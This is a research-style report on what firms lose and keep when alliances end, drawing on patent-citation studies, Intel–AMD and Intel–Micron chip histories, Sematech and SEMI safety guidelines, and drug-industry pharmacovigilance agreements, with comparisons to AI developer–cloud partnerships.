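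People can see within minutes whether a quicker way to fold a paper boat works. The merits of a safety practice are often harder to see, because a check may find nothing for a year and nobody sees the accidents it prevents. Someone who brings a safety practice to a new company therefore needs colleagues who will take their judgement seriously before there are results to show. The newcomer could make the merits more visible by running the old company's test on the new company's model in their first weeks. If the test exposes a fault that the team had missed, the team has evidence beyond the newcomer's word.

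In the paper boat experiments, a better routine was a more productive one, and no routine could put anyone in danger. Safety practices, by contrast, usually add steps. Suppose a new check delays each release by two days and prevents one serious failure in every 50 releases. On average, a team would accept 100 days of delay for each failure it avoided, and most of its members might never see such a failure. To a team that cares mainly about release dates, the check would look like the 12-fold boat, which groups rejected even when they shared an identity with the newcomer. The 70% adoption rate therefore probably overestimates how often groups would adopt safety practices that slow work down.

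On the other hand, AI researchers may care about preventing harm, while students have no comparable reason to care about paper boats. A newcomer at a company also has months to make their case, rather than a single session. Companies can also hire someone with the authority to impose a practice, whereas the newcomers in the boat experiment could only try to persuade the people on either side of them.

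## Statistical studies of what firms lose and keep when an alliance ends

For years, claims about what companies had learned from their alliances rested largely on managers' accounts. An executive at an American industrial company, for example, said of its Japanese partner of 20 years, "They learned the business from us." Mowery, Oxley and Silverman repeat this complaint in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (1996), but object that scholars had drawn very broad conclusions from a few such stories. Their own study used patents instead, which companies file for their own reasons and anyone can count.

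### Patent citations as a trace of learning

A published patent describes an invention and lists related earlier patents. If a company's patents begin to cite its partner's more often, the company has probably learned something from the partner. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, because patent examiners add citations to work that the inventors may never have seen, and companies can have strategic reasons for what they cite. *Firm Strategic Behavior and the Measurement of Knowledge Flows with Patent Citations* (Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi, 2019) discusses the problem of strategic citation.

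Researchers often combine the citations in both directions into one number. In Özman and Llerena's *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, the overlap between two firms is

overlap = c₁₂ / c₁ + c₂₁ / c₂

Here c₁₂ is the number of citations in firm 1's patents to firm 2's, c₁ is the total number of citations in firm 1's patents, and c₂₁ and c₂ are the same counts for firm 2. Suppose a small biotechnology firm's patents contain 500 citations, 20 of them to its partner, a drug company, and the drug company's patents contain 1,000 citations, 10 of them to the biotechnology firm. The overlap is 20/500 + 10/1,000 = 0.05. If the drug company later cites the biotechnology firm in 30 of its 1,000 citations, the overlap rises to 0.07. It would also rise to 0.07 if the biotechnology firm instead cited the drug company in 30 of its 500 citations, so the total cannot show which partner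 won a learning race.

Mowery and colleagues compared how much partners' technologies overlapped before and after they formed an alliance. Partners learned more from each other when they jointly owned a business than when they only had a contract. In at least some alliances, how much a firm learned also depended on how much related expertise it already had. But in a substantial share of alliances, the partners' technologies grew further apart, as might happen when one company designs an advanced chip and leaves the manufacturing to the other. Grant and Baden-Fuller argued that such partners want to use each other's knowledge rather than acquire it. When they part, each may be less able to do the other's half of the work than it was at the start. A cloud company that had left all testing for dangerous abilities to its AI partner would be in this position.

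Judging by citations, allied firms pass more knowledge to each other than unallied firms do, but less than units of the same company do. Allied firms pass on more when they are close together and have similar technology and lines of business. Firms in similar businesses are also more likely to compete, so some of the partners that learn most from each other may also have the most reason to end the alliance.

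How much partners learn from each other also depends on the length of the alliance. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, found that learning from a partner first rises over time and then falls. Özman and Llerena found a similar curve in 128 technology alliances from the mid-1980s, with the most learning after alliances of medium length. They measured learning using patents that the partners applied for in the five years after each alliance ended. If AI alliances follow the same curve, partners would lose less new learning by loosening an alliance in its tenth year than in its third. But Özman and Llerena compared ended alliances only with each other, so they could not measure the effect of the ending.

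### After an early ending

*Does separation hurt?* (Hohberger, Kruger and Almeida, 2020) compares research alliances in the life sciences that ended early with others that did not. The data span 13 years, according to an article by Esade, the business school where Hohberger and Kruger worked.

Firms whose alliances end early may have been weaker all along, so simply comparing them with other firms could make earlier problems look like effects of the ending. Hohberger and colleagues therefore matched terminated alliances with similar ones that continued, then compared how much the firms on each side had changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm that loses its partner goes from 10 inventions a year to 9, while a matched firm that keeps its partner goes from 10 to 12. The estimated loss from the ending is three inventions a year rather than one, which is accurate only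 if the first firm would otherwise have risen to 12 inventions as well.

Firms innovated less after an alliance ended early, and their inventions covered a narrower range of technologies. According to Esade's article, the loss accelerated over time, and the researchers found no evidence that falling innovation had caused the endings. Neither the abstract nor the article gives the size of these effects.

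Innovation fell, but the researchers found "no relevant drop" in what firms learned from their former partners, though Esade's article says this learning most likely continued at a lower level. Innovation may have fallen because a partner also brings money, equipment and joint projects, and the two companies may have made inventions together that neither could have made alone.

The effects depended on the firm, particularly its other alliances, and very little on the features of the alliance that had ended. This is a reason to consider who else a cloud company and a developer each work with, as well as the contract between them, when asking what either would lose if their alliance ended.

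It is less clear where firms turned for knowledge after the alliance ended. The study's abstract states that their knowledge acquisition became "less externally oriented", which suggests that they relied more on their own earlier work. Esade's article states that it became more externally oriented. This is unlikely to be a misprint, because the article calls the result contrary to expectations and offers reasons for it. The abstract deserves more weight because it is the researchers' own summary in a peer-reviewed journal. However, a survey of 286 high-tech firms in China's Yangtze River Delta fits Esade's version. It found that firms acquired more knowledge after an alliance ended early because they looked for substitutes elsewhere.

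Whether a developer turns inward or looks for substitutes after losing a partner would matter for safety. One that turned inward would keep running its own tests and might miss the same dangers each time, while one that looked for substitutes might bring in outside testers. The evidence conflicts, so neither outcome can be predicted with confidence.

### Help from a former partner, or a close watch on a rival

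Firms may go on citing a former partner because they still use what they learned during the alliance. Their scientists may also still talk to each other, since personal ties often outlast contracts. Or a firm may follow its former partner's work more closely because the two now compete. Esade's article mentions both personal ties and this closer monitoring, and it advises managers to limit the continuing "leakage" of knowledge.

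The dates of the cited patents would help separate these explanations. If a patent describes work that began after the split, the firm citing it cannot have learned of that work during the alliance. But we cannot tell from a citation whether a friend at the other company explained the invention or a lawyer found it in a database.

Companies can learn much more by watching rivals in drug research than in AI safety. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a drug company can follow a former partner's research without its help. No office publishes an AI developer's private test questions, its most worrying results or its procedure for deciding on a release. A cloud company that loses access to these can learn only from what the developer chooses to make public. The finding that firms' learning from former partners did not clearly drop therefore applies better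 to published safety research than to unpublished tests.

Patents also fail to capture skill. *Closing Open Innovation* (Holgersson, Wallin and colleagues, 2022), a review of how research partnerships end, describes an inventor who worked with a chemical engineering firm on a new process for making chips. A few European customers found the process promising enough to buy pilot plants, but then the inventor and the firm fell out over rights and pay. The plants still needed the inventor's knowledge, and the inventor offered to consult for the customers. The dispute ended that too, though it would not have changed any patents on the process.

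The fall in innovation is probably more relevant to AI safety than the citation results. Under the theory, former partners might keep their existing safety tests but build fewer new ones. Judging by the life-science results, the new tests might also cover a narrower range of dangers, and the loss might grow over the years. But a small biotechnology firm that loses its partner may also lose much of its research budget, while OpenAI found a new backer in Amazon as its ties with Microsoft loosened. A developer that can replace its partner's money that easily might lose much less.

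### Why the alliance ended

Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure, and companies do not end alliances at random. Holgersson and colleagues list reasons such as one partner having learned enough, the two companies' skills becoming too similar, conflict, and changed priorities. A study by Reuer and Zollo, which the review cites, found that most research alliances between biotechnology and drug companies ended for reasons other than failure. Acquisitions can also end alliances. *Acquisitions Can Nix Existing Partnerships*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that the odds of a drug-industry alliance ending are 11% greater if an acquisition affects one of the partners. For alliances that a buyer inherits from the company it buys, the odds are 1.78 times those for alliances in general.

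Each of these causes could affect research even if the ending itself did no harm.

| Why the alliance ended | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|
| One partner had learned enough | It goes on citing the other's patents without needing more help |
| The joint research was failing | Both partners have fewer inventions to patent |
| One partner changed its priorities | It invents less in the old field and cites the other less |
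| Another company bought one partner | Scientists leave or change projects, and inventions fall |

Hohberger and colleagues' check helps show whether falling innovation caused the alliances to end. It does less to rule out a common cause of both, such as a new chief executive who closes an alliance and cuts the research budget in the same year.

The reason a company leaves an alliance also matters for safety knowledge. A cloud company that leaves because it has learned to test models itself takes that skill with it. One that leaves because it no longer wants to build AI may dismiss the people who had the skill.

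AI alliances are also hard to fit into such a study because they have so far loosened without ending. Microsoft and OpenAI would count as a surviving alliance, as would partners whose relationship never changed. If loosening does some of the damage these studies test for after an ending, the surviving group would include damaged alliances and the comparison would underestimate the harm.

Reuer and Zollo (2005), in *Termination outcomes in research alliances*, found that firms with experience of the same partner had more favourable outcomes when an alliance ended, especially if neither held shares in the other or in a joint business. General experience of alliances did not help, and complex alliances had worse outcomes. Microsoft and OpenAI's long history together should therefore help them, but their alliance is extremely complex, which should make a favourable outcome less likely.

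### What investors learn from an ending

Share prices offer another way to estimate what a firm loses when an alliance ends. In *Premature R&D alliance termination and shareholder returns*, Eslami, Eshghi and Sadeh (2023) examined 116 announcements that a drug-research alliance had ended early. They calculated the abnormal return on each firm's shares, which is the part of the price change that the movement of the whole market doesn't explain. If a share would have been expected to rise 1% that day based on the market but fell 2%, the abnormal return is minus 3%. The average abnormal return was minus 3.21%, a loss of about $321 million for a company worth $10 billion.

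Investors reacted more negatively when the firm's partner alone ended the alliance than when the firm or both companies ended it. They reacted less strongly to the end of long alliances, which Eslami and colleagues take as a sign that the firm had already gained most of what it could.

A firm's share price may fall because the end of an alliance reveals bad news, rather than because it destroys value. A partner that drops a drug may have seen disappointing results that investors have not, although about half of the drugs that lose a partner stay in development, according to Citeline's *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs*. Eslami and colleagues advise managers to leave an alliance before their partner does if they see that it is bound to end. Leaving first would not improve a poor drug. If both partners followed the advice, each would also have a reason to leave at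 the first sign of trouble, which might end alliances that could have recovered.

The average loss may also be specific to the drug industry. *Shareholder value creation following terminations of technological alliance by innovative firms* (Koval, Iurkov and colleagues, 2025) studied 240 unplanned alliance endings between 1985 and 2020 and found gains as well as losses. The result depended on how heavily a firm relied on innovation, how new its knowledge was and how well it could obtain outside knowledge in future.

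None of this measures safety knowledge. Investors care about expected profits, and a company that dropped a slow safety review when it lost its partner could become more valuable, at least until something went wrong. But which partner leaves probably does matter for safety. A company that plans to leave has time to copy documents, train its own testers and build replacements for shared tools, while its partner may not learn that the alliance is ending until access stops.

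### Learning to guard knowledge

An alliance can also change how a company handles the next one. *Do Firms Learn from Alliance Terminations?* compares 99 terminated biotechnology alliances with 99 surviving ones. It argues that firms design and manage alliances better after earlier ones have ended, which makes the later alliances less likely to end. A company may also become more secretive.

Friedmann, Lavie and Rademaker's working paper *Does the Predator Become the Prey?* (2022) studied 529 alliances that 87 East Asian firms formed between 1999 and 2015. Many such firms had learned from Western partners and later had valuable technology of their own to protect. The researchers used patent citations to measure how much knowledge a firm had absorbed from one partner and how much its next partner then absorbed from it. Firms that had learned more from the first partner gave away less to the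 second.

Friedmann and colleagues argue that a firm learns how its partner's defences work by getting past them. These might be confidentiality agreements, network firewalls, or splitting a process between teams so that no outsider sees all of it. The firm can then copy the defences that worked and repair the weak ones. The benefit diminishes, because a confidentiality agreement is easy to copy, while splitting up a process may require a company to reorganise its work. The effect was also weaker after alliances that covered many activities. The researchers' explanation is that a firm with many routes to its partner's knowledge has less need to study the defences.

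The study infers protection from a lack of citations, but that lack could have other causes. A firm that had absorbed a lot might have moved into a specialised field that its next partner had little interest in, or chosen a next partner that was poor at learning.

If the explanation is right, loosening could make safety knowledge spread less with each new alliance. A cloud company that has spent years working around a developer's restrictions knows which ones worked. When it has its own models and takes on a new partner, it can guard its test results more closely than the developer did. But secrecy can also deprive the company of a chance to learn. Friedmann (2022), in a thesis on learning in alliances, shows that a firm can learn by watching how a partner uses knowledge leaked to it, provided that the leak is not excessive and the partner combines the knowledge with something new. Similarly,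 if a former partner adapted one of a developer's tests to a new danger, the developer could learn from the new version, provided the partner let it see the results.

Secrecy is also part of safety, because a developer has to keep criminals and foreign governments from stealing its models. Restricted access, firewalls and divided work all help prevent theft. A partner that learned these defences from a careful developer would have gained safety knowledge, although it could also use them to keep other developers from seeing its test results.

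## Chip industry histories: when partners became rivals and when they left the field

Patent statistics can show that a company kept citing a former partner, but not whether it could still make the partner's products. The chip industry offers better evidence of this, partly because two allies, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), spent years in arbitration over what each owed the other.

### Intel and AMD

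Around 1980, Intel wanted its 8086 processor design to become the market standard. Computer makers often preferred chips available from more than one company, so chipmakers commonly licensed a competitor to make and sell their designs, a practice called second sourcing. Intel approached AMD, which would have to give up its relationship with another chipmaker, Zilog. AMD had one bad experience behind it as Intel's second source and feared losing access to later generations, so it wanted a long contract. The Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994) describes what followed, based on the arbitrator's findings.

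Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement in February 1982. Each could make chips the other had designed, paying a royalty and receiving the technical information it needed. AMD could buy the rights to the 8086 for cash, and in 1984 it agreed to pay royalties for two successors, the 80186 and 80286. After 1985, AMD would have open access to Intel's range if Intel had accepted enough AMD designs in exchange. A formula set each design's value by its size and complexity. Intel could therefore keep its newest chips from AMD by refusing AMD's designs.

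In mid-1984, Intel decided to be the only supplier of its next processor, the 386. It kept the decision secret because customers might have hesitated to adopt a chip with a single supplier, and AMD might have turned to a Japanese partner. One internal memo recommended reassuring AMD through "regular management contact and formal meetings". Another, from 1986, described Intel's strategy as "to keep talking".

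Regular meetings are therefore weak evidence that partners are sharing anything. The same applies to the safety and security meetings that a spokesperson promised when Microsoft left OpenAI's board, although there is no sign that those were a pretence.

AMD had realized by mid-1985 that Intel would not take the designs that could earn AMD rights to the 386, but it did not seek arbitration until April 1987. Intel then gave notice to end the agreement, arguing that AMD had failed to offer designs of equal value. According to Tech Monitor, Intel complained that the only suitable design, a hard disk controller, was late and partly based on an Intel chip.

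The arbitration took four and a half years and 355 days of hearings, and the arbitrator found fault with both companies. Intel had acted in bad faith, though the contract did not oblige it to accept the designs that would have earned AMD the 386. AMD had waited too long, and the arbitrator blamed its "inertia" for the success of Intel's plan. The arbitrator therefore denied AMD the hundreds of millions of dollars it wanted for lost profits, but granted it a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel technology in the version of the 386 that AMD had built by then. An appeals court revoked the licence in June 1993 (Los Angeles Times, 1993), and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 1994 by four votes to three.

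AMD left the alliance knowing how to make the earlier chips. Intel asked the arbitrator to withdraw AMD's right to make the 80186 and 80286, but it could not take back what AMD's engineers had learned. AMD had to reverse-engineer the 386, which meant taking a finished chip apart, studying its structure and designing an original chip that did the same job. US law allows this. The 386 became available in July 1986, and AMD's version followed four years and eight months later, in March 1991. Part of that delay came from AMD's hesitation in starting the work.

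Intel and AMD argued for years about what AMD was allowed to copy. AMD relied on a 1976 agreement for the right to copy Intel's microcode, the basic instructions built into a processor. Intel disputed this, and AMD began writing its own microcode. AMD's *Form 10-Q*, a report to investors, reproduces a federal court's findings from a separate 1994 trial about whether AMD could copy one portion of Intel's next processor, the 486. The two companies eventually licensed their patents to each other in a *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2001).

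AMD could rebuild the 386 because anyone could buy one. A cloud company that had lost access to its AI partner's work could similarly pay to use the partner's released models and study which requests they refuse. But the partner's private tests and results are not for sale, so the cloud company could probably reconstruct less of its partner's safety knowledge than AMD could of the 386.

### Intel and Micron

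Intel's alliance with Micron, a memory manufacturer, ended differently. Under a 2005 agreement, the two companies jointly owned IM Flash, which made the memory chips that store data in phones and solid-state drives. In February 2012, Intel sold Micron its stake in two of the venture's three factories for about $600 million, half in cash and half as credit for future chips (Vättö, 2012, *Intel Sells Some of Its IMFT Stake to Micron*). Intel stayed in the joint research, and the partners continued to split the output of the third factory, in Utah, according to StorageReview.

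In 2018 the research alliance loosened too. According to a company statement carried by TechPowerUp, Intel and Micron would finish the third generation of their flash memory together and develop later ones separately, but would still work together on 3D XPoint, a new and faster kind of memory. That October, however, Micron announced that it would buy Intel out of IM Flash, paying $1.5 billion in cash and taking on $1 billion in debt (bit-tech, 2018). Shilov (2018) pointed out in *What Next for 3D XPoint?* that the Utah factory was the only source of 3D XPoint for Intel's Optane products, so Intel would need a supply contract with its former partner.

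Intel then left the memory business in stages. In October 2020 it agreed to sell its flash business to SK hynix, a South Korean memory company. Intel handed over its solid-state drive business, a factory in China, and some employees and intellectual property at the first closing. It received $7 billion then and another $1.9 billion at the final closing, according to Shilov, in *Intel and SK hynix close NAND business deal*. Meanwhile Micron stopped developing 3D XPoint and put the Utah factory up for sale but kept its intellectual property, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Memory Fab and Cease Further Development*. Intel later closed Optane, at a cost of $559 million on top of an estimated $7 billion in earlier losses, according to Gwennap, in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*.

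The split probably was not the main cause of these exits. 3D XPoint reached the market two years late and fell short of its promise even while the partners were working together. But the split left Intel dependent on a supplier that soon lost interest in the product.

Intel's knowledge of flash memory survived after Intel left the business because SK hynix bought the factory, employees and intellectual property together. No similar deal protected 3D XPoint. Micron still legally owned its part of the technology, but engineers who stop making a product lose practice and move to other work. If an AI developer left the field, what happened to its safety knowledge might likewise depend on whether a buyer wanted its testers as well as its models.

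### How rising costs thinned out the leading edge

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology after a length in nanometres. Newer generations have smaller numbers, although the numbers no longer match any dimension of the chip. WikiChip's *Technology Node* lists the companies with a factory for each generation of processor-type chips.

| Generation | First year, approximately | Manufacturers |
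|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 or 40 nm | 2007 | 14 |
| 32 or 28 nm | 2009 | 10 |
| 22 or 20 nm | 2012 | 6 |
| 14 or 12 nm | 2014 | 6 |
| 10 or 8 nm | 2016 | 3 |

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, counted 25 leading-edge manufacturers in 2002–03 and only four in 2014–16: Intel, Samsung, Taiwan's TSMC and GlobalFoundries. These counts include companies that reached a manufacturing generation after it was no longer new, so they can exceed the number of companies at the leading edge at one time.

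Thompson and Spanuth think rising costs are a very plausible reason that chipmakers left the field. The cost of a leading-edge factory rose by 11% a year over 25 years, reaching about $7 billion in 2017. Including the cost of developing the manufacturing process, the increase was 13% a year, while the chip market grew by only about 5% a year. The survivors could cover the difference by taking over the sales of companies that left. If the number of equal-sized companies fell from 25 to four, each survivor's share of the market would rise from 4% to 25%, or by about 14% a year. Together with the market's growth, that is enough to pay for the rising costs. The calculation is rough because Intel was much bigger than the rest.

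Chipmakers also held costs down by sharing research. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports a survey of 12 major chip companies that found nearly 200 research collaborations. When the industry moved to larger silicon wafers, groups of chipmakers worked out joint requirements for the new equipment (Semiconductor Digest, *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*), so each company did not have to order machines to its own specification.

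An invented example shows how sharing development costs can keep companies in the field, but perhaps not for long. Suppose a new generation of chips costs $3 billion to develop and $7 billion for a factory, and a company expects to earn $9 billion from it before these costs. Alone, the company would lose $1 billion. If it splits the development cost with a similar company and each builds its own factory, each pays $8.5 billion and makes a small profit. If all costs rise by half for the next generation and earnings do not, each would pay $12.75 billion even with sharing, and both would leave.

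The example also shows how one departure can cause another. If one partner pulls out of the original project, the other would have to pay the full $10 billion, so it leaves too. When an alliance that kept two companies at the leading edge ends, the industry can therefore lose both.

GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's factories, left the leading edge of chipmaking in August 2018. It put its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely, cut staff and moved many of its best engineers to older generations (GlobalFoundries, 2018). The company said too few customers wanted the newest chips. Ten months earlier, it had been installing the extremely expensive machinery for the process, and its executives had expected limited production by the end of 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. The company survived, and had revenue of $6.79 billion in 2025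 from more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC still compete to make the most advanced processors, according to Yole Group. Production is even more concentrated than that count suggests, because TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026). But the number of chip designers need not shrink with the number of manufacturers, since AMD still competes with Intel in processors while relying on other companies' factories.

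### Sematech and the cost of research

Sematech is the best-studied attempt to share research among American chipmakers. Fourteen of them, including Intel, AMD and Micron, formed the consortium in 1987 because they feared losing the industry to Japan. The US government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Executives reported that knowledge spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction", but smaller companies complained that they could not spare their best engineers.

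Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members of the Sematech consortium with non-members over time and estimated that membership reduced companies' own research spending by about 1.4% of sales. The members in their data had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow interpret the reduction as members no longer duplicating each other's research.

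The estimate is shaky, partly because only six of the 14 members were among the 71 companies in the data. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found substantial errors in the reported results, and their estimates remained imprecise when they added more companies and years. Their own results still suggest that members spent somewhat less. They also argue that lower spending does not show why companies cooperated, since in some economic models companies that plan their research jointly also spend less. They give more weight to the fact that members kept paying for Sematech after the government subsidy ended in 1996.

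If sharing did save money, the partners in an alliance that loosens must either pay for the same work twice or do less of it. In safety testing, doing the work twice has an advantage. Suppose a developer and a cloud company each test the same model, and each team would find 70% of its dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss only 30% of 30%, or 9%, and find 91%, compared with 70% for a single shared team. Loosening could therefore improve testing if both companies keep testing the model and warn each other.

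Sematech's knowledge also reached non-members. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members a machine developed with Sematech's help, but Sematech suspended this rule in 1991. By then it was spending more than half its budget on projects with equipment makers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had strayed from developing new manufacturing processes. Companies that had left or never joined could still improve their factories by buying the better equipment.

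### Safety work that outlived the consortium

Chip factories use chemicals that can poison workers, catch fire or explode. Many of the industry's safety guidelines come from SEMI, an association of chipmakers and their suppliers. Its S2 guideline covers environmental, health and safety requirements for manufacturing equipment. SEMI describes S2 as the starting point of its own safety programme, so S2 is not good evidence that Sematech's knowledge spread.

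SEMI S30, on materials that can burn or explode, is much better evidence. According to Semiconductor Digest, it grew from work presented at a Sematech-sponsored workshop in San Diego in 2013. SEMI E150, a guide to training people who work on chipmaking equipment, has similar origins. Solid Performance Solutions, a training company, traces it to a council that Sematech and its suppliers' association set up in 1992. In October 2006, SEMI approved a group to write the guide, and the group finished a draft by May 2007 because it could build on the council's work.

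Sematech has since wound down, but its contributions remain in use. SEMI still lists S30 among its guidelines and published a technical revision of S2 in July 2024. SEMI owns these documents and did not depend on Sematech for members or money. Its committees continue to write new guidelines, and its members share safety concerns in working groups, so the industry kept a way of producing new safety knowledge as well as the old documents. Because the guidelines deal with equipment, a chipmaker can ask for a machine that meets them without knowing who did the original research.

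It is less clear what happened to the tacit knowledge that engineers on loan to Sematech may have picked up from colleagues, such as which warning signs of a fire people tend to overlook. The documents' survival also does not show that factories follow them or have fewer accidents.

### A new rival or an exit

AMD became a rival while others left, and the bigger difference between them was in their markets, not their know-how. Intel's 386 was very successful, and its customers liked to have a second supplier. GlobalFoundries had skilled engineers and was close to production, but it could not find enough customers for its newest process. Intel had spent more than a decade developing memory with Micron, but it was losing money on Optane.

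AMD also had time to copy the 386, because the design was fixed and customers still wanted the chip years later. By contrast, a company at the leading edge of manufacturing has to pay for the next generation before it knows whether the current one will make money.

A company can leave a field more easily if it has other business. Intel could keep selling processors after it gave up memory, and GlobalFoundries had customers for its older generations. An exit is more likely when costs grow faster than sales and the partner has something else to sell. A loosening alliance is most likely to produce a new rival when the partner can do all the work itself or buy what it lacks, customers want an alternative, and sales can pay for the next generation. Large cloud companies have the money and customers to become rivals in AI, but they also have other products to sell if they leave.

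These few well-known cases are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs. Second suppliers that quietly left the field left no court records, so AMD's success probably makes it look as though partners became rivals more often than they did.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Patents matter less in AI than in the chip industry. AMD needed legal protection even after it had built a working chip of its own, and it later exchanged patent licences with Intel. AI training methods are largely trade secrets, so a former partner that works one out by itself usually needs no permission to use it. Legal disputes may therefore delay a new AI rival less than they delayed AMD.

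A chip manufacturer must own its factories, and six companies hold over 60% of the world's chipmaking property, plant and equipment by value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). AI developers can rent computing power instead, which makes it easier to enter the field. The cost of training could still force some of them out, as factory costs did to chipmakers. A cloud company might also leave the field more readily than a chipmaker, because it can rent its training computers to other customers.

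The largest difference between chips and AI is probably the speed of copying. AMD took almost five years to bring out its own 386. A partner that already has an AI model's files can run a copy immediately, and a partner without the files may be able to train its own model on that model's output, as one cloud company planned to do. Safety guidelines take longer to spread. SEMI's training guide had more than a decade of earlier work behind it and still took a year from approval of the writing group to publication. An AI developer can release several models in a year.

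## Drug partnerships: contracts and rules that preserve safety data

The SEMI safety guidelines outlived Sematech because SEMI, an association outside the consortium, owned them. Drug companies have a stronger safeguard, because the law requires whoever sells a medicine to collect reports of harm, with or without a partner. Companies that share a drug also sign a pharmacovigilance (safety monitoring) agreement, usually separate from their main contract, that specifies which reports each must send the other and how quickly.

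Drug partners need a contract for sharing safety data because either company may hear of a problem. A patient with a rash may phone the company named on the box, but its partner abroad ran the clinical trials and would recognise the rash as unusual. The licence holder, the company with a regulator's permission to sell the drug in a particular country, is legally responsible for the safety work even if it pays a partner to do it.

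### What the agreement covers

The partners first have to decide who holds the global safety database, the collection of reports about the drug from every country. The company that invented an innovative drug normally holds it. In one contract excerpted in Law Insider's *Adverse Event Reporting; Pharmacovigilance Agreement*, the drug company Aptose sets up the database and pays for it. A contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Pharmacovigilance Clause in Contracts* requires each partner to keep a database for its own territory and exchange data with the other. Separate databases cost more, but they leave each company with a working system if the partnership ends.

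The agreement also sets deadlines for partners to share reports of adverse reactions. In the EU, a licence holder must submit a report of a serious reaction within 15 days of receiving it, and of a non-serious one within 90 days. Partners need to share reports sooner than that to leave time for processing. Singer, Pileggi and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, collected the deadlines in 378 agreements from 18 drug companies. When a drug in a clinical trial was suspected of causing a death or a life-threatening reaction, 79% of agreements gave the partner four or five days to pass on the report. For other serious trial reactions, about 70% allowed eight to ten days.

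Deadlines varied much more for drugs already on sale. Common deadlines for non-serious reactions ranged from one day to 60. Singer and colleagues think this is partly because companies interpret the rules differently. Some companies also reassess every case a partner sends, so they want cases earlier. Partners often spend a long time negotiating these details, even though the law already specifies what they must report.

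Partners must also avoid counting one patient twice. A patient and a doctor may report the same reaction to different companies, or several companies may find it in the same medical journal. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of published studies, describes 141 reports in a US database that linked quinine to a dangerous loss of blood platelets. Of these, 28 (20%) were duplicates. Duplicates can make a harmless drug look dangerous, and sorting them out takes time that reviewers could spend on real risks.

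Audits show whether a partner is doing what it promised. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which has applied since February 2026, covers companies that do safety work on a licence holder's behalf. Their contracts must describe each company's role and how they exchange data, and the company doing the work must accept audits by the licence holder and inspections by regulators. It cannot subcontract the work without written consent. Auditors and inspectors may examine its work even if the contract does not yet include these terms.

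The agreement should also cover the end of the partnership. DDReg Pharma, a company that sells regulatory services, advises partners to agree on who will keep the database, how to transfer it and who can access old reports. TransCelerate, an industry group that publishes a template for these agreements, also offers guidance on separate contracts for transferring a database. Neither source shows how many companies settle these matters in advance, and Singer and colleagues' results do not cover termination.

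Some duties continue after the contract ends. A licence agreement involving Pfizer and the Medicines Patent Pool, excerpted on Law Insider, requires the drug's manufacturer to keep its safety system running until the agreement terminates or, if some duties outlast it, until the manufacturer has fulfilled them. While the agreement runs, the manufacturer must tell Pfizer and the Pool about any adverse reaction within 24 hours.

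### One report, before and after a split

Suppose company A invented a drug and licensed company B to sell it in France under B's brand name. On 1 March, a doctor in Lyon tells B that a patient taking the drug is in hospital with liver failure. B checks that it has the four things an international standard requires: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspected drug. If one is missing, B must try to get it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets out this standard, which took effect in the EU in March 2026.

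B must submit the report by 16 March to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, in an electronic format that has been compulsory there since June 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance* (2026). B's agreement with A gives B five days to send A the report, so A has it by 6 March. A adds it to the global database and decides which other regulators need it. In many countries the deadline is counted from the day B heard from the doctor, so A has ten days left. If the doctor later adds that the patient was also taking another medicine, B sends out a second version.

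What happens to a similar report after the partnership ends depends on who keeps the licence.

| | During the partnership | A takes back the licence | B keeps its licence and makes the drug itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports to the EU database | B | A | B |
| What B owes A | Every report, within five days | Possibly any report that still reaches B | Probably nothing |
| Where A gets reports from France | B | Doctors and patients in France | The EU database |

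Medicines for Europe's *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement (“PVA”) required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2022) explains that the licence usually returns to the inventor when a partnership to sell an innovative drug ends. The doctor in Lyon may still phone B out of habit. B no longer has a licence, so whether it must forward the report depends on local rules and on any duties that outlast its contract. The report could be missed because B may no longer employ anyone to read it.

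B is more likely to keep its licence if the drug is no longer under patent. Medicines for Europe, an industry association, says the two companies no longer need an agreement once B also stops buying supplies from A, because separate factories and records gradually make the drugs different products. Regulators have not endorsed this position. Without an agreement, A no longer receives B's reports, but it can still learn of some cases among B's patients, including the one in Lyon, because EU rules require licence holders to monitor EudraVigilance.

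Medicines for Europe goes further and argues that nobody needs a single database of every report about an off-patent drug. It says that if five large databases show no sign of a problem separately, combining them will not reveal one. This is doubtful for rare reactions. Suppose five companies each have two reports of liver failure, and each investigates only after receiving five. None of them would investigate, but a combined database would contain ten reports. But all five companies might have received reports about the same two patients, so combining databases helps only if somebody removes the duplicates. The association's argument is stronger for old drugs whose rare reactions doctors already know, and its members would save money if regulators accepted it.

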